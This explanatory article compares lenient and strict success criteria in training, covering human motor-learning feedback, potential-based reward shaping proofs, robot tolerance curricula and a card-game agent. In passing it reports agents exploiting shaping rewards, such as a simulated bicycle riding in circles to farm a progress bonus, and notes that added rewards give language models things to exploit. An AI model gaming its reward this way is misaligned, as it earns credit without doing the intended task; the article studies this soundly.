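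Later, without feedback, the 10% group was more consistent than the group that had received every correction. Sherwood also compared absolute constant error, the size of a person's average error after early and late attempts cancel out, which corresponds to how far the learner's aim is off in the worked example. The groups did not differ reliably in this measure, during practice or afterwards, even though a person in the 10% group could have always moved 15 milliseconds late without being told. So the wide band made people steadier without any detectable drift in their aim, which is the opposite of the habit a lenient criterion might be expected to leave.

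Silence may help because it stops people from correcting errors that were only noise. Suppose that a learner's aim is already perfect and that attempts vary at random with a standard deviation σ. If the learner shifts the aim after each attempt to cancel the whole error, each new error is

error = new noise − previous noise

and its standard deviation is √2 × σ, or 41% more than if the learner had left the aim alone. A band wide enough to cover most of the noise removes the temptation. This explains steadier practice better than it explains steadier performance after all feedback has stopped, and for that researchers usually turn to the guidance hypothesis. On this view, constant corrections guide people so well that they never learn to sense their own errors, and they do worse once the corrections stop.

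In 1990, Lee and Carnahan tested whether correcting learners only when their errors fall outside a set band helps simply because they receive fewer corrections. They paired each learner who had a band with another who was corrected on the same numbered attempts, regardless of how that second learner had done. The learners with a band were more consistent in the later test, which suggests that it also matters which attempts go uncorrected. Only they could infer from silence that an attempt had been good.

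Feedback can be loosened without loosening the goal. *Effects of Bandwidth Goals and Bandwidth Knowledge of Results on Motor Learning* tested the two separately by giving four groups either an exact time to aim for or a range of acceptable times, combined with either exact feedback or bandwidth feedback, which doesn't report small errors. After 100 practice attempts, the groups with bandwidth feedback had learned more, whichever goal they had. People could therefore benefit from bandwidth feedback while still aiming for an exact time.

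The effect doesn't always appear, and it did not appear in Kirazci's own bandwidth experiment. In *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning and performance of a golf putting task*, 56 people putted without seeing the result. It made little difference whether they were told the result of every putt or of only half, with feedback becoming less frequent as they practised. A band can also be too wide. In *Thin bandwidth knowledge of results (KR) improves performance consistency on motor skill acquisition*, people practised a timed sequence of key presses, and a narrow band made them more consistent than a 20% band did. In these experiments, the benefit was mainly consistency, and they did not test whether it survives a second task.

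### Shrinking and expanding the band

*Using Bandwidth Knowledge of Results to Alter Relative Frequencies During Motor Skill Acquisition* (Goodwin and Meeuwsen, 1995) comes close to comparing lenient-to-strict training with strict-to-lenient, because the band changed during practice for some groups. For 100 attempts, 120 people were randomly assigned to four groups. One group had a 0% band, meaning a correction after every attempt, and another had a constant 10% band. The band shrank during practice for a third group and expanded for a fourth. Ten minutes and 48 hours later, half of each group took the test with feedback and half without.

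Among those tested without feedback after 48 hours, the group that went from a lenient to a strict standard performed about as poorly as the group held to the strict standard from the first attempt. Frequent corrections at the end of practice seemed to do as much harm as frequent corrections throughout. A shrinking band produces frequent corrections at the end because errors that were acceptable at first no longer are.

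A bad habit left by the lenient start probably doesn't explain this result, because it should have made the shrinking-band group do worse than the group with no leniency at all, and the two performed similarly. Both groups finished under strict criteria, which suggests that people came to depend on the corrections they were getting just before the test. The early part of a shrinking band may not even have felt very lenient, since beginners make large errors and many of these would fall outside a wide band.

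The comparison also depends on how the learner will eventually perform. Someone who will perform without feedback, like a golfer on the course, needs practice judging their own movements, and an expanding band provides it. That practice is less useful to a learner who will keep getting feedback on every attempt. To isolate the effect of the lenient start, an experimenter would have to shrink the band for one group and keep it narrow for another, then give both the same long final stretch of practice with few corrections before testing them.

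## Shaping rewards in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent has only its rewards to learn from, whereas a golfer knows to aim for the hole even when a coach accepts a near miss. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward, which is extra reward for progress, whenever the agent rode towards the goal. There was no penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Some later accounts, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), describe the bicycle as circling the goal. In the original passage, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, it circles the starting point.

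Part of every circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned the bonus again, so circling was a sensible response to the rewards rather than an old habit. A lenient criterion can go wrong in the same way, because it amounts to the strict criterion plus a bonus for some attempts that the strict one would reject. The theory of shaping rewards can therefore help to separate two problems. A bonus can make the wrong behaviour earn the most reward, or it can leave behind a behaviour that is no longer rewarded.

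### A bonus that takes back what it gave

Suppose the agent rides the bicycle from 3 units away from the goal to 2, then back to 3. If it gets a bonus of 1 for each unit it moves closer and no penalty for moving away, its total reward is +1 per lap. If the bonus instead equals the change in closeness, the agent gets +1 on the way in and −1 on the way out, so its total reward is 0.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In the example, this could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s', it receives the bonus

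F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

on top of its normal reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The theorem states that adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Any policy that earns the most with the bonus also earns the most without it, and the other way round.

The proof comes from adding up the bonuses along a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with each one discounted for its delay:

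F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. After T steps, the sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on forever and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the trainer can remove that term by setting the potential of every end state to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same total bonus, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal for the same reason.

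The loop shows how much difference this makes. Let γ be 0.99, let the goal pay 10, and start the agent 3 steps away:

| Total discounted reward | No bonus | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |

With the progress-only bonus, looping earns about four times as much reward as arriving. The potential-based bonus adds exactly 3 to the total reward for both behaviours, so arriving keeps its lead of 9.8. With discounting, the steps of the loop earn +1.02 and −0.97, so a single lap earns a small shaping reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against saying that loops earn no shaping reward at all. The theorem rules out an agent raising its total reward by looping.

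Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, the trainer can't rule out that it will make a worse policy optimal without knowing more about the task. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the trainer has to check.

### The same effect from different starting values

A potential-based bonus can also be interpreted as a set of initial expectations about reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved this for Q-learning, a common method in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. Each Q-value estimates the future reward from taking a certain action in a certain state. After each step, the agent moves the Q-value for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

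Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the bonus, and the other receives none but starts with all its estimates for each state s higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, they change their estimates by the same amount at every step.

Suppose a step in the loop goes from distance 3 to distance 2 and earns no normal reward. If the first learner's estimates all start at 0, the bonus of 1.02 is the whole gap between its old estimate and what it has just observed. The second learner starts with estimates of −3 at distance 3 and −2 at distance 2. After discounting, the −2 becomes −1.98, which is 1.02 higher than −3, so the second learner's gap is the same.

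The two learners also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for a state. This is true of learners that always take the action with the highest estimate, those that do so with occasional random exceptions, and those that use softmax, which favours actions with higher estimates without always choosing them. Wiewiora says the result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, the family that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds exactly for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

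A potential-based bonus therefore acts like an initial habit that learning can overwrite. If each update moves an estimate 30% of the way to its new target, less than 3% of the starting value remains after ten updates. Some of the bonus's effect lasts longer because the targets include estimates for neighbouring states, which also had starting values. But this effect keeps fading as long as the agent keeps visiting those states and trying the different actions.

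The starting values can still greatly affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the estimates start too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start too high and the environment has no randomness, the time grows only polynomially, which is much slower. High estimates encourage exploration because every action the agent tries turns out worse than its estimate, which makes the untried actions look better. With low estimates, the first mediocre action it tries can look like the best available.

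The potential in the loop example has this weakness. If the bicycle falls over at distance 3 and the fall ends the attempt, the agent receives a bonus of 0 − (−3) = 3 all at once. Riding to the goal would give the same total bonus plus the reward of 10, so falling is not the optimal policy. But an agent that has never reached the goal has never received the 10, and may at first learn to fall.

A good potential comes close to the true value of each state. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated that value in a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

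### A pit that paid less than the goal

The theorem covers only which policy is optimal. As Bahrpeyma notes, it does not cover what a learner will do with limited training, and a learner that explores too little may never find the optimal policy.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a small example from a teaching tool. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid, earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't end the attempt. Two squares are pits, and entering either ends the attempt. The agent normally loses 10 points for entering a pit, but Jueng changed this to a reward of 5. The agent then learned to go to a pit in all 10 runs, and every training attempt ended in one.

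The goal still paid more. It was eight steps away and the nearest pit was four, and γ was 0.95, so from the start the two routes were worth

goal: 0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) ≈ 6.38

pit: 0.95³ × 5 − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.00

The pit becomes the better choice only if its reward exceeds about 7.77. At 5, the agent would have earned more reward by walking on to the goal. But the pit was closer, and entering it ended each attempt before the agent could discover anything better, even though it took random actions 30% of the time.

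Jueng also tried a pit reward of 20. The agent again went to a pit in all 10 runs, but now that was the optimal policy. More exploration should eventually lead the agent to the goal when the pit reward is 5. At 20, the trainer has to change the reward, because more exploration would only confirm that the pit gives the highest return.

The pit reward stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment doesn't test whether a habit outlasts its reward. The reward also isn't a potential-based bonus, but the experiment does show that an agent can fail to learn the optimal policy even when the reward leaves that policy unchanged, which is all the theorem guarantees. This agent would probably have recovered if Jueng had restored the penalty of 10, because it kept entering the pits and would have lowered its estimates each time. Marsh and Johnson's pigeons had no chance to relearn, because they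 never pecked the key whose value had changed.

### Why a temporary tolerance is not a potential-based bonus

In the worked example, the learner has to hit a point on a line. Using a tolerance of 2 instead of 0.5 is equivalent to adding a bonus of 1 for every attempt that misses by between 0.5 and 2. Each attempt is a complete task that begins in the same state and then ends. Since end states must have a potential of zero, a potential-based bonus would be −Φ(start) for every attempt, regardless of how far it missed. The tolerance bonus is therefore not potential-based, because it is 1 for a near miss and 0 for a miss of more than 2.

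When a learner is very consistent, as in the worked example, the tolerance lets off-centre aim earn as much reward as good aim, but never more. The best policy under the strict rule is still optimal under the lenient rule, but so are many policies that will fail when the strict rule applies.

Partial credit can even make the wrong policy the only optimal one. Suppose a safe answer always earns half marks, while an ambitious one is fully right 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. The safe answer then averages 0.5 and the ambitious one 0.4, whereas all-or-nothing marking would reduce the safe answer to 0 and leave the ambitious one at 0.4. A potential-based version would give points as the work progressed and take them all back at the end, so the learner would get early guidance but no lasting credit for an incomplete answer.

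Trainers of language models also use shaping rewards, such as rewards for an answer's length or format, or for progress through its steps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that each added reward gives the model something else to exploit.

### What remains after the bonus ends

Once the trainer withdraws the extra reward, the strict policy is optimal again, but the agent still has the policy or estimates it learned with that reward. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, make this point about their own bonus, which rewards actions that are more common in the agent's best attempts than in its recent play. The bonus isn't potential-based and fades to zero during training. They note that the fading removes the distortion of the reward but doesn't undo the earlier updates or turn the agent into one that trained without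 the bonus.

This is a mathematical observation, and the bonus's lasting effects may be useful. An agent trained with the bonus added to PPO, a standard algorithm, scored higher than PPO's published results on 36 of 49 Atari games. The paper also gives a limit on the damage from a bonus that never fades. If the bonus changes the reward by at most b per step, the best policy under the changed reward earns at most 2b/(1 − γ) less true reward than the best possible policy. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that limit is 200b, so even a small bonus could in principle lose a lot of true reward over a long task.

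How long a bad habit lasts depends partly on how the agent learns from failure. For example, an agent might leave a lenient phase nearly always using a loose method, which it expects to earn 1, and expecting only 0.2 from a precise method. Under the strict rule, the loose method earns 0. A Q-learner that moves its estimate 30% of the way toward the reward it receives after each attempt will rate the loose method at about 0.17 after five failures, and will then prefer the precise one.

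Other agents adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. In the simplest version, an action becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that follows, so an attempt that earns 0 changes nothing. If such an agent chooses the precise method once in 1,000 attempts, it will need 1,000 attempts on average to earn a reward it can learn from. Many practical versions subtract the expected reward from the reward received, so failures at first make the loose method less likely. But if the expected reward falls to zero before the agent has changed its behaviour, failures stop having any effect.

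The timing of the removal may matter too. *Action Shaping* (2026) studies a temporary component inside an agent's network instead of a bonus, and finds that whether trainers can safely remove it depends on how training has gone so far. A potential-based bonus is safer to change during training. Bahrpeyma describes a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showing that the potential can change over time without affecting the optimal policy, as long as each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, so that the terms still cancel. A shrinking tolerance has no such guarantee, so trainers have to test whether the agent keeps up.

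## Robots whose error tolerance tightens during training

A goal counts as reached when the robot, or the object in its hand, comes within a tolerance ε of a target. Training starts with a large ε and reduces it towards the precision that the job needs. Robotics researchers often use the agent's success rate to decide when to reduce ε, so that the agent can keep up.

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, used a simple version of this rule. They trained a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand to pick up a block and move it to one target after another. The final tolerance was 1 cm, which an untrained agent almost never met. They therefore began at 7.5 cm, checked the agent's performance from time to time, and cut the tolerance by 10% whenever the agent was managing more than three successes in a row:

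ε ← max(0.9 × ε, 1 cm)

Tightening the tolerance from 7.5 cm to 1 cm takes 20 cuts. Cuts this small would suit even the narrowest learner in the worked example. A cut from 1.1 to 0.99 would lower that learner's success rate from 84% to 46%, and the tolerance would then stay at 0.99 until the learner improved.

### Practising at several tolerances

*Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues, 2018) tested whether loose tolerances help an agent that must eventually be precise. A simulated arm with two joints had to bring its tip to a target, which moved to a new random place after each attempt. The reward was 0 when the tip was within a tolerance ε of the target and −1 otherwise. The tolerance could be 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 or 0.05 in the simulator's units of distance.

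Some agents always trained at 0.02. Others got a random tolerance for each attempt. A third set mostly got whichever tolerance their success rate was changing fastest at. To find it, the experimenters tested the agent every 1,000 steps on ten targets at each tolerance, which gave a score between 0 and 1. They then calculated the agent's "competence progress" at each tolerance:

cp = |sum of the last three scores − sum of the three before| / 6

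The chance of practising at tolerance i was

P(εᵢ) = cpᵢ⁴ / (cp₁⁴ + cp₂⁴ + cp₃⁴ + cp₄⁴)

Suppose the scores at 0.05 rise from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while those at 0.02 go from 0, 0.1 and 0 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Progress is then 0.2 at the loose tolerance and 0.05 at the strict one. The fourth power turns that fourfold difference into a 256-fold one, so the agent practises almost entirely at the loose tolerance. Once it has mastered that tolerance, its score there levels off and practice shifts to stricter ones. Because a falling score also counts as progress, the agent also goes back to a tolerance at which it is getting worse.

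As a result, the agents trained mostly at loose tolerances for about the first 150,000 steps, and by the end they trained almost only at 0.02.

Fournier and colleagues tested every agent at a tolerance of 0.02, with ten runs of each kind. After the same number of steps, the agents with random tolerances did better than those that had always trained at 0.02, although only about a quarter of their attempts had been at that tolerance. The agents with adaptive tolerances learned fastest and ended up the most accurate, so the lenient phase helped. Most of the human studies lack this comparison with learners trained only on the strict criterion.

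Three features of the experiment may have made leniency unusually safe. First, the agent always received the current error tolerance, ε, as an input. Without it, the same arm position would end one attempt but not another, and the agent would learn from contradictory signals. Knowing the tolerance also allows an agent to be precise only when it has to be, whereas a pupil may not know that the marking has changed.

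The tolerances were also nested. As Fournier and colleagues point out, a movement that meets a strict tolerance also meets every looser one, so nothing the agent learned about precise reaching was ever wrong. Tightening would be harsher in the polygon task because it would reverse the correct answer for some pairs.

Finally, the target kept moving, which forced the arm to make different movements even though the experimenters had switched off random exploration because it hurt performance. An agent that practises reaching for a single fixed point could lose much more of the variation in its movements before the standard rises.

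### A schedule fixed in advance

Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Reaching using Continuous Curriculum Learning*, tried a schedule that ignores how well the agent is doing. They cite Skinner, who taught a pigeon to bowl by shaping. Their learner was an industrial robot arm that had to bring its hand to a given position and orientation. The tolerance followed a "cooling function":

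ε = e_m + ((s − k)/s)^α × (e₀ − e_m)

Here e₀ is the starting tolerance, e_m the final one, k the current round of training and s the number of rounds over which the tolerance shrinks. With α = 1, the tolerance shrinks in a straight line. Luo and colleagues used α = 0.8, which makes it shrink more slowly at first, so 57% of the extra tolerance remains halfway through the schedule.

They compared this schedule with training at the final tolerance from the start, using ten runs of each. One version of the task also penalised the robot for its distance from the goal, so it got some guidance even when it failed. In that version, the tolerance started at 0.15 (metres for position, radians for orientation) and shrank over 1,000 of the 3,000 rounds. In the other version, every failure brought the same small penalty. The tolerance started at 0.25, because the robot learned nothing from a stricter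 start, and shrank over 2,500 rounds.

| | Strict from the start | Tightening schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Success with distance penalty | 95.0% | 98.2% |
| Success without distance penalty | 0% | 71.5% |
| Training time with distance penalty | 22 h 29 min | 18 h 2 min |
| Training time without distance penalty | 52 h 30 min | 19 h 41 min |

The success rates come from simulation, and those on the real arm were within about one percentage point. The groups trained for the same number of rounds, but an attempt ended as soon as it succeeded, so the robots on the tightening schedule used fewer steps, yet they did at least as well under the final standard.

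The second row of the table is the simplest case for leniency, since the strict learner had no successes to learn from. The first row is more informative about habits, because both groups could learn the task. The lenient start did no visible harm there, but robots in that version had 2,000 rounds at the final tolerance, plenty of time to correct a sloppy aim. Luo and colleagues don't give a figure for the final tolerance in their text, so it is hard to judge how precise a robot had to be to succeed.

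They also argue that jumping between a few preset tolerances, as Fournier's agents did, could make training unstable on a more complex robot. That is plausible, but they didn't compare their smooth schedule with a stepped one, only with strict training.

### Tightening on a dexterous hand

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of this practice. The researchers trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object to one pose (position and orientation) after another. They trained separate controllers for a knife, a lightbulb, a rubber duck and a wineglass. Training began in simulation with a tolerance of 2 cm and 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees).

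Every ten control steps, the computer adjusted the standard based on the last 500 goals. If the hand had completed more than 50% of them, the standard moved 1/2,048 of the way towards its final level, and if it had completed fewer than 49%, the standard moved back by the same amount. The difficulty therefore never rose by much at once. Chuang and colleagues also rewarded progress towards the goal with a form of potential-based shaping, so the hand gained nothing by hovering nearby.

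Their comparison with strict training is less favourable to leniency than the older comparisons. In three runs of each kind with the knife, the hand completed 1.87 goals per episode with no curriculum and 1.33 with the curriculum that tightened the error tolerance. A second curriculum left the success criterion alone but made the task easier at first, starting with unrealistically grippy surfaces and making them more slippery. The hand completed 2.14 goals per episode with that curriculum alone and 2.27 with both.

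But besides changing the tolerance, the first curriculum moved the goals further away as training went on and required the hand to hold the object in place for longer. Any of these changes could have slowed learning. Chuang and colleagues think the curriculum did not help because it delayed training at full difficulty, which would mean lost time rather than a bad habit. The comparison seems to have covered 10,000 rounds of training, while the controllers they later used on the robot trained for more than 24,000 in this stage alone. A longer comparison could show whether the gap closes.

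The four finished controllers give a better idea of the lasting effects of a lenient start. All of them began at the same tolerance and later trained only at their final settings, but the wineglass controller's final tolerance was 1.5 cm and 0.3 radians, looser than the others'. The table shows how often each controller reached its goals in simulation when it received the object's position directly.

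| Object | Within 2 cm and 0.4 radians | Within 1 cm and 0.2 radians |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.8% | 91.2% |
| Lightbulb | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Rubber duck | 92.1% | 88.4% |
| Wineglass | 88.6% | 67.7% |

Three controllers lost less than 4 percentage points under the stricter test, so starting with a 2 cm tolerance had not stopped them from becoming precise. The wineglass controller lost 21 points, which may be partly because a wineglass is awkward to handle. Still, the pattern suggests that a robot's precision depends more on its final tolerance in training than on its initial one.

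An easy start isn't always best for robots either. Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk with a faulty leg. Starting with a leg that didn't work at all and gradually restoring its strength worked better than starting with a strong leg and weakening it. They varied the difficulty of the task but kept the reward rule the same, so the study didn't test lenient success criteria.

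### From 6 cm to 1 cm over 60 billion frames

Gupta, Lum and colleagues (2026) kept a very loose tolerance for much longer in *EigenDEXplore*. They trained a simulated arm and hand to bring tools to a series of target poses. For the first 9 billion frames, or simulation steps, a pose counted as reached if the tool was within 6 cm and 50 degrees of it. They then tightened the tolerance towards 1 cm and 8 degrees and continued training to 60 billion frames.

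Their aim was to compare four ways of controlling and exploring with the hand:

- Joint-Space commands each joint separately and explores by adding random noise to each one.
- Eigen-Space commands only a small set of coordinated movements taken from recordings of human hands.
- Eigen-Residual combines the two kinds of command.
- EigenDEXplore commands each joint separately but adds human-like coordinated noise to its exploration.

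While the tolerance was loose, the three methods that used human movements (Eigen-Space, Eigen-Residual and EigenDEXplore) all beat Joint-Space, with five runs of each method. EigenDEXplore averaged 10.6 successes in a row, compared with 7.9 for Joint-Space. As the tolerance tightened, Eigen-Space lost its early advantage, while Eigen-Residual and EigenDEXplore kept learning. At the end of training, EigenDEXplore reached 14.1 successes in a row, Eigen-Residual 12.0 and Joint-Space 4.9.

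Eigen-Space more likely failed the strict standard because its commands were too coarse than because it had picked up a sloppy habit. Nine coordinated patterns account for 90% of the variation in the human data for this hand, but the hand has 22 joints, and fine adjustments may need finger movements that no mixture of the patterns can produce. If so, the controller would have failed the strict standard even if it had trained under it from the first frame. The loose tolerance didn't create this limit, but it hid it for 9 billion frames, which is a real problem for engineers who choose a design based on early results.

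The long phase also had only one run per method, because each took about a week. Gupta and colleagues chose the median run from the first phase, which avoids starting from a lucky or unlucky one, but chance could still have greatly affected the later results. Petrenko and colleagues found that results on similar tasks varied widely from run to run. The final ranking is therefore uncertain, particularly the small gap between 14.1 and 12.0.

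Even a single run can show that a long lenient phase doesn't necessarily trap a learner, and at least two controllers kept improving under a tightening standard after 9 billion frames at a very loose one. To find out whether the lenient phase slowed them down, Gupta and colleagues would have needed to compare them with a controller trained at 1 cm and 8 degrees throughout.

### Poor aim or poor eyesight

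A robot that fails a strict test may have learned to be imprecise, or it may be unable to measure its remaining error. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) separated these explanations. Its robot hand used a depth camera to turn objects to a target orientation. A neural network estimated the remaining angle, and the hand stopped when the estimate was small enough and its own movements had slowed.

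The researchers had counted errors of up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) as success, and then tested the controller in 1,200 simulated trials with a tolerance of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

| What told the hand when to stop | Success at 0.4 radians | Success at 0.1 radians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated angle | 72.3% | 25.9% |
| True angle | 80.9% | 67.4% |

The controller's apparent sloppiness in the first row came mostly from errors in estimating the object's angle, rather than from having learned to be only roughly right. The drop shrank from 46 percentage points to 13.5 when Chen and colleagues supplied the true angle. When the object was within 0.1 radians of the target, the estimate agreed only 29% of the time, so the hand often moved past a position where it should have stopped. More practice under a strict criterion might have done little for this controller without a better estimate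 of the angle.

With a tolerance of 2 cm, a version of Chuang's robot hand that relied on a camera reached 1 to 5 percentage points fewer goals than the version that received the object's position directly. At 1 cm, the gap was 9 to 31 points. The camera version had also trained at the loose tolerance, by imitating the more precise controller, so lenient training could explain the wider gap. Chuang and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the camera locates the object less precisely. Training the camera version at 1 cm would help show which explanation is right.

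### How the robot moves

Studies of tolerance schedules seldom measure how the robot moves. Fournier and Luo compared lenient and strict starts by success rate, which does not measure where in the permitted zone the robot ends up or how it gets there. Two controllers could both succeed 95% of the time while one heads for the centre and the other stops just inside the edge, as Herrick's rats did with their lever presses. None of these experiments compares the movements of robots that started with a loose tolerance with those of robots that had a strict one throughout.

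How a robot moves can matter a good deal once it leaves the simulator. Chen and colleagues at first counted any attempt that turned the object to the right orientation as a success. In simulation, the robot hand learned to steady the object there anyway. On the real robot, it often overshot and swung back and forth around the target, which they attributed to delays, noisy sensors and differences in physics. They then added a second requirement, that the fingers and the object be nearly still. Chuang and colleagues likewise required the hand to hold the object at the goal, so that it would learn to settle there instead of passing through.

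Gupta and colleagues report that after the long training, their Joint-Space controller typically pinched a real tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of the two fingers beside it. It often needed several attempts to pick the tool up, and its grip tended to slip. Their EigenDEXplore controller held tools with its fingertips, much as a person would. It completed 82% of the steps in four tool-use tasks, compared with 33% for the Joint-Space controller.

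The pinch is the closest thing in these studies to a lasting bad habit. It may have been good enough for the early tolerance of 6 cm and 50 degrees, then persisted through 51 billion frames of stricter training. But both controllers had the same lenient phase and only one ended up with the pinch, so leniency can't have been the whole cause. Gupta and colleagues suggest that independent noise in each joint makes a coordinated grip hard to discover, which fits the idea that a learner gets stuck when its exploration no longer reaches anything better. The loose tolerance would be partly responsible if the pinch was already there at 9 billion frames and a controller trained strictly from the start did not develop it.

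## A card-game agent after the rules became stricter

An agent that plays a card game can respond to a stricter rule on one card by leaving that card out of its deck, whereas a robot that has to reach every target can't avoid a tightened tolerance. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that left the card out, then restored the old rule to see whether the agent would take the card again.

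Wang and colleagues' agent, SpireZero, plays *Slay the Spire 2*, a single-player game whose developers revise the rules every few weeks. The player builds a deck of cards while fighting through three acts, and one game takes several hundred decisions. SpireZero learns only from its own games, with a reward of 1 for winning and small bonuses for progress. They trained a separate copy for each playable character. At the highest difficulty, the copies for the five original characters win 73% of their games on average.

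One update changed 57 cards, including *Forgotten Ritual*, which belongs to a character called the Ironclad. Before the update, playing this card always produced energy, which is needed to play other cards. Afterward, it produced energy only if the player had exhausted another card (removed it for the rest of the fight) in the same turn. The update is therefore a natural experiment on stricter success criteria. It lowered the Ironclad copy's win rate by 10 percentage points, and restoring the old rule for this card alone brought all 10 back.

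### What the agent did with the stricter card

Under the old rule, the Ironclad copy took *Forgotten Ritual* about three of every four times it was offered. As the copy trained under the new rule, that share halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. The agent's win rate recovered within three to five hours, after about 3% of the experience that training from scratch had required. It had learned to win without the card rather than to use it in the stricter way.

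If the lenient rule had left a sloppy habit, the agent should have kept playing *Forgotten Ritual* too early and getting nothing for it. Wang and colleagues checked this in fights where the agent held both that card and one that could enable it. The agent rarely played the ritual too early. When the researchers made the enabling play for it, the agent often played the ritual next, but it seldom made the enabling play itself.

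The lenient phase probably doesn't explain that failure either. SpireZero almost never takes cards that are useful only in combination, whereas expert humans take the most famous of these cards roughly 33% to 50% of the time they are offered. AlphaDefect, an independently built agent for the same game, also neglects such cards. A copy of SpireZero trained under the new rule from the start would therefore probably have ignored *Forgotten Ritual* too, although Wang and colleagues report no such comparison.

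Cards that need partners are hard to discover because taking the first one brings no benefit. If an agent independently takes each of two such cards in one offer out of 50, it will get both about once in 2,500 pairs of offers. The update abruptly turned a single rewarding choice into two choices that were rewarding only together. A trainer who controlled the rule could have let the card produce half its energy without a partner for a while. The agent might then have kept the card long enough to find the combination.

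### After the old rule returned

Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule. The adapted agent had 156 chances to take the card and never did. This isn't surprising in itself, because the agent's network had not yet trained on the restored rule.

For roughly the first 200 million decisions of the training that followed, the agent still didn't take the card. It started taking it again only because the game occasionally put a copy into its hand during a fight. From those few occasions, its preference for the card slowly grew, reaching about half its former level after 400 to 500 million decisions. At the reported training speeds, that takes between 14 hours and two days.

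Wang and colleagues compare this with the hot-stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) described in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners who repeat whatever has worked become biased against options that initially look worse than they are. They stop trying those options and so never discover their mistake, whereas they keep trying options they overrate and eventually learn their true value. Marsh and Johnson's pigeons, which never pecked the newly rewarded key, had the same problem.

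The bias doesn't require the learner to avoid the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The expected final averages after a good and a bad start are

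first average +1: (2 × 1 + 10 × 0)/12 = 0.17

first average −1: (2 × −1 + 1 × 0)/3 = −0.67

The effect of the good start mostly fades, but most of the effect of the bad one remains. Over all possible starts, the learner's expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. The bias disappears with enough further trials.

Unlike an estimate lowered by bad luck, SpireZero's low estimate of the card was accurate at first, because the card really was worse under the new rule. The estimate became wrong only when the rule changed back, and by then the agent had almost no way of finding out.

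An agent can also leave an option unused when that option never had a lenient phase. A later update strengthened 12 cards of another character, the Fool. Before the update, the agent almost never took eight of those cards, and after 300 million further decisions it still almost never took them.

Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias, but it also keeps learners longer with options that really are bad. SpireZero already learned in very small steps and still dropped *Forgotten Ritual* completely. Slow learning may protect an option through a short run of bad results, but this card had a long run of them.

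### Making the agent try again

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the agent could learn combinations if it had the relevant experience. In half of an agent's training games, they made it take every card related to exhausting that the game offered. They excluded these forced choices from the policy's learning signal, so the training did not directly teach the agent to take the cards.

In its other games, where it chose freely, the agent began to take *Stoke* first, which works alone, then *Feel No Pain*, which needs *Stoke*, and then *Dark Embrace*, which needs both. Evidently the network could learn such combinations and had only lacked experience with *Stoke*.

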